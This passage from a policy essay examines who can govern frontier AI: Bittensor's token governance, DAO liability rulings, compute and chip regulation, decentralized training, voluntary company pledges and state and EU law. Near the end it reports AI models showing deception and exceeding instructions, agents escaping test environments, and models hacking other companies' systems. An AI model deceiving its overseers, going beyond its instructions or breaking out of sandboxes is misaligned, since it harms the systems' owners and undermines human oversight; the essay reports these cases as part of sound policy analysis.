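Steeves acknowledged that the sales changed the subnets' payments, but only as any other holder's trades would. Steeves also admitted to temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, on the grounds that Dare was removing honest criticism. According to The Block, Steeves didn't respond to the claim about who controls the three keys.

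Outsiders can't easily tell who was right about the motives. But even Steeves's version is awkward for token governance, because it means a rich holder can reduce a team's funding just by selling, without any special privilege or vote. According to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*, Steeves announced a departure from the role of foundation chief executive and admitted that the chain wasn't yet fully decentralized.

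Bittensor has designed a replacement, which its *Governance Plan*, last updated on 3 August 2026, described as still in development. Two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal, which would then go to at most 32 reviewers, half chosen by the size of their stake and half from the owners of the highest-priced subnets. The proposal would take effect automatically unless at least 51% voted against it. This would add a real check on the Triumvirate, but the reviewers would be the network's biggest stakeholders, and people affected by its AI models would have no seat.

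### DAOs in court

US courts have been unreceptive to some founders' hope that a DAO would be out of the law's reach because it has no headquarters or directors. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued Ooki DAO for running an unregistered platform for leveraged crypto trading. According to the CFTC, the platform's founders had transferred it to the DAO to try to make it enforcement-proof. In June 2023 a federal court in California held that the DAO was a "person" the law could punish, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website shut down.

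Mafrur takes the Ooki ruling as a sign that people who participate in a decentralized organization may still be personally liable. The ruling is a fairly weak precedent because the CFTC won by default after the DAO never appeared in court.

Lido runs a service for people who lock up ether to earn rewards. Andrew Samuels bought its tokens, lost money, and sued Lido DAO and several of its large investors for selling unregistered securities. Defendants contested the suit, but in November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria in California ruled that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido DAO was a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all the partnership's debts. He let the claims proceed against three investment firms as alleged partners: Paradigm, Dragonfly and Andreessen Horowitz. He dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because Samuels hadn't alleged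 enough involvement in running the DAO. The ruling did not decide whether anyone owed Samuels money.

Gerard warned that investors in The DAO risked unlimited personal liability because it had no company behind it. If a model from a DAO-governed frontier lab helped someone cause $10 billion in damage, victims might sue the token holders who had voted to release it. That risk would give cautious token holders a good reason not to vote, and few people vote in DAOs already.

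A DAO can limit its members' liability by registering a company or foundation, but a government can then license, inspect and fine that entity. Ocean Protocol and Fetch.ai both maintain formal legal entities, which Mafrur says can also serve as a point of contact for regulators.

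## Computing power, company promises and state law

A government can find a frontier AI developer more easily than it can find the members of a DAO. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips and as much electricity as a town, in buildings that are hard to hide. This is a major reason policy researchers give the state the central role in governing frontier AI.

### Why regulate chips

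Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the case in detail in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Once someone publishes data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. But two people can't use the same chip capacity at once, and whoever holds a chip can cut everyone else off from it. Regulators can also count chips and look up their speeds to estimate how large a model a data center could train.

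The supply chain for advanced AI chips also depends on a few companies. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. It relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Unlike a smart contract, a rule that binds one of these firms affects AI developers who never agreed to it. US export controls on chipmaking equipment already work this way.

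In early 2024 the largest AI supercomputers drew dozens of megawatts. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites predictions that frontier training runs will need five gigawatts by 2030, enough to power New York City. Ownership of AI computing power has also become more concentrated. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

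Governments own little of this hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the public sector's share of AI supercomputer capacity at about 15% in 2025, down from about 60% in 2019. A state that wants to limit a training run therefore needs a law to make a company comply.

Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data center doesn't reveal what it is running. The owner would have to monitor its customers and report on them, which threatens privacy. They also warn that controls on computing could concentrate power, and recommend exempting small-scale computing. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, so anyone who shares Castor and Gerard's suspicion of regulation that shields large companies from competition may be wary of the paper, although the exemption would spare most of OpenAI's smaller rivals.

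The exemption also answers part of an objection from Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. His argument seems right for small models, which run on ordinary machines, but much less convincing for frontier training, as long as that needs industrial sites.

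One option Sastry and colleagues list is multiparty control over risky training runs, where several parties would have to approve a run before it started. Something like a DAO could in principle be one of those parties. But its voters' power would depend on a law, because somebody would first have to make the chips' owners install the lock that blocks unapproved runs.

### Training over the internet

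The case for regulating chips is weaker if developers don't need large sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that people often confuse: distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several data centers, and decentralized training, which has no central coordinator.

Large companies already train models across several sites, but this does little to hide them. Heim and Konstantin Pilz, a fellow compute governance researcher, told Transformer in 2025 that fears about such training were overstated. According to the article, only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, even counting all their locations together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases and watch for the construction work of laying fiber-optic cable between sites.

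The article adds a caveat about reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. This training needs less communication between chips, so it may not require big sites or new cables. If it becomes the dominant method, governments will find the sites harder to spot, but they could still track a dozen owners.

Crypto proponents are more interested in networks of independent owners. In ordinary training, chips update each other several times a second, and home internet connections are far too slow for that. Decentralized projects instead have each participant train a separate copy of the model for a while. The participants then exchange compressed summaries of what changed, merge them, and all resume training from the merged version.

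Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the largest frontier models. The computing power used in decentralized runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

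Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are solvable but doubts that decentralized networks can gather enough hardware to catch up this decade. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer protein-simulation project that, at its peak, had enough raw computing power for a training run on the scale of GPT-4. A more ambitious comparison is Bitcoin's network, which has equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips would pay for a frontier-scale run. These examples suggest that the largest decentralized networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold. Skeptics should take the Bitcoin figure seriously, because token rewards persuaded strangers to buy that much hardware.

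Proponents' best result so far is Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with the right hardware could join or leave without approval, with rewards paid through Bittensor. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy about 94% of the time. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, including one of commonsense reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%).

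However, LLaMA 2 dates from 2023. Jack Clark notes in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant used perhaps 160 chips at a time, while modern frontier models train on tens or hundreds of thousands. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such projects hope to challenge, but a rough calculation supports his point. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, which gives about 5 × 10²³ operations for Covenant. That is no larger than the runs Epoch AI had estimated to be about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs.

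Covenant was also less decentralized than its description suggests. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-center chips. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but no more than 20 in any round. A validator scored their work and chose which updates to merge, and the updates passed through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. A government that wanted to stop the run could have started with the validator or Cloudflare. Pluralis Research later used a wider pool of 330 mostly consumer-grade machines to train the model described in *Agora* (2026), but that model had only 8.6 billion parameters.

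These projects are small now but may grow. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that distributed training could weaken compute rules unless regulators adapt them.

Even if decentralized training caught up, a network that trained a frontier model without any state's permission would gain no say over what OpenAI or Google builds. It might not control its own model either. Covenant AI released its model under an open license, so anyone can run it and no vote can recall it. Kryś and colleagues describe a "no off-switch" problem, in which a fully decentralized network has no obvious point where anyone could intervene. Intervening would then be as hard for a DAO as for a regulator.

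Pluralis hopes that the people who train a model will own it together. That could keep a community in control after training, but the owners would be far fewer than the people the model affects. Kryś and colleagues also see decentralized training as a possible check on the power of large companies. That is a good reason to want more developers, but somebody would still have to stop a reckless developer.

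### What company promises are worth

Tokens and laws would matter less if companies reliably kept their promises. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting risks. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

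The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is too high to fit its scores for individual companies.)

A zero means only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company had kept its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish proof, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. Some of the high scores also mean little. Companies that made no audio or image models passed the watermarking items automatically, and all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising.

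The study therefore can't show whether the pledges changed anyone's behavior. Its most useful finding is that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its pledges, because nobody had set up a way to check. A DAO that held a lab's bond would lack the same evidence when it voted.

OpenAI has since provided a better example of voluntary restraint. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in September the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

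OpenAI's decision to give up the release is evidence against the view that company promises are worthless. OpenAI had called the model state of the art in software engineering and science, and it made the decision while preparing for an expected public offering. The decision also shows the limits of a score based on published documents, since OpenAI had failed the indicator for empowering its trust and safety teams in the study by Wang and colleagues.

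But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. It could also have weakened the standard. Less than four weeks earlier it had released GPT-6 Astra, which, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its own framework. OpenAI again made the decision itself, though it added protections and may have been right to release the model.

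A company that takes its promise seriously restrains itself, but other labs don't have to follow its example, which gives them a chance to get ahead. In August OpenAI paused some work on models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down because its own measures were good enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### What law adds

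Law can turn some of these promises into duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework, though a company can still write a weak one.

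New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits address the main problem Wang and colleagues found, because an auditor can examine evidence that a company won't publish.

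The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. New York's first fine would be 0.002% of the same company's revenue, so the American laws will have to deter companies more through publicity and audits than through fines.

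All of this falls well short of what supporters of compute governance want. Neither California nor New York requires a license to train a model. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to remain able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Members introduced it in July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked into the systems of the start-up Hugging Face, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Lieu has urged Congress to pass the bill this year.

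Lawmakers also have to decide whom to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticize rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and math. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large developers at the company level, for example by covering those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research. New York's revenue test partly follows this approach.

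Dean Ball, a prominent critic of compute thresholds, had earlier doubted that governments could control AI at all. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, warns that trying to do so could drive much of AI development "into the dark". Yet the 2025 paper still proposes a better statute rather than tokens.

State law has limits too. States may define a frontier developer differently, so a model could fall under the law in one state and not in the next. Governments can also reverse their own rules. Wang and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, while the voluntary commitments were not. And an industry that spends heavily on elections has the means to weaken statutes.

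Borders are a harder problem because the European Commission can keep a model out of Europe but can't stop a company from training it in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Export controls on chips can limit training abroad, but only while a few companies in cooperating countries make the essential equipment.

Most of these powers are also untested. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, so neither has been enforced. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the European law's research exemption covers such testing, according to an October report in The Next Web. If they are right, the law doesn't cover accidents that happen before a model goes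 on sale, which are among those that supporters of compute governance most want to prevent.
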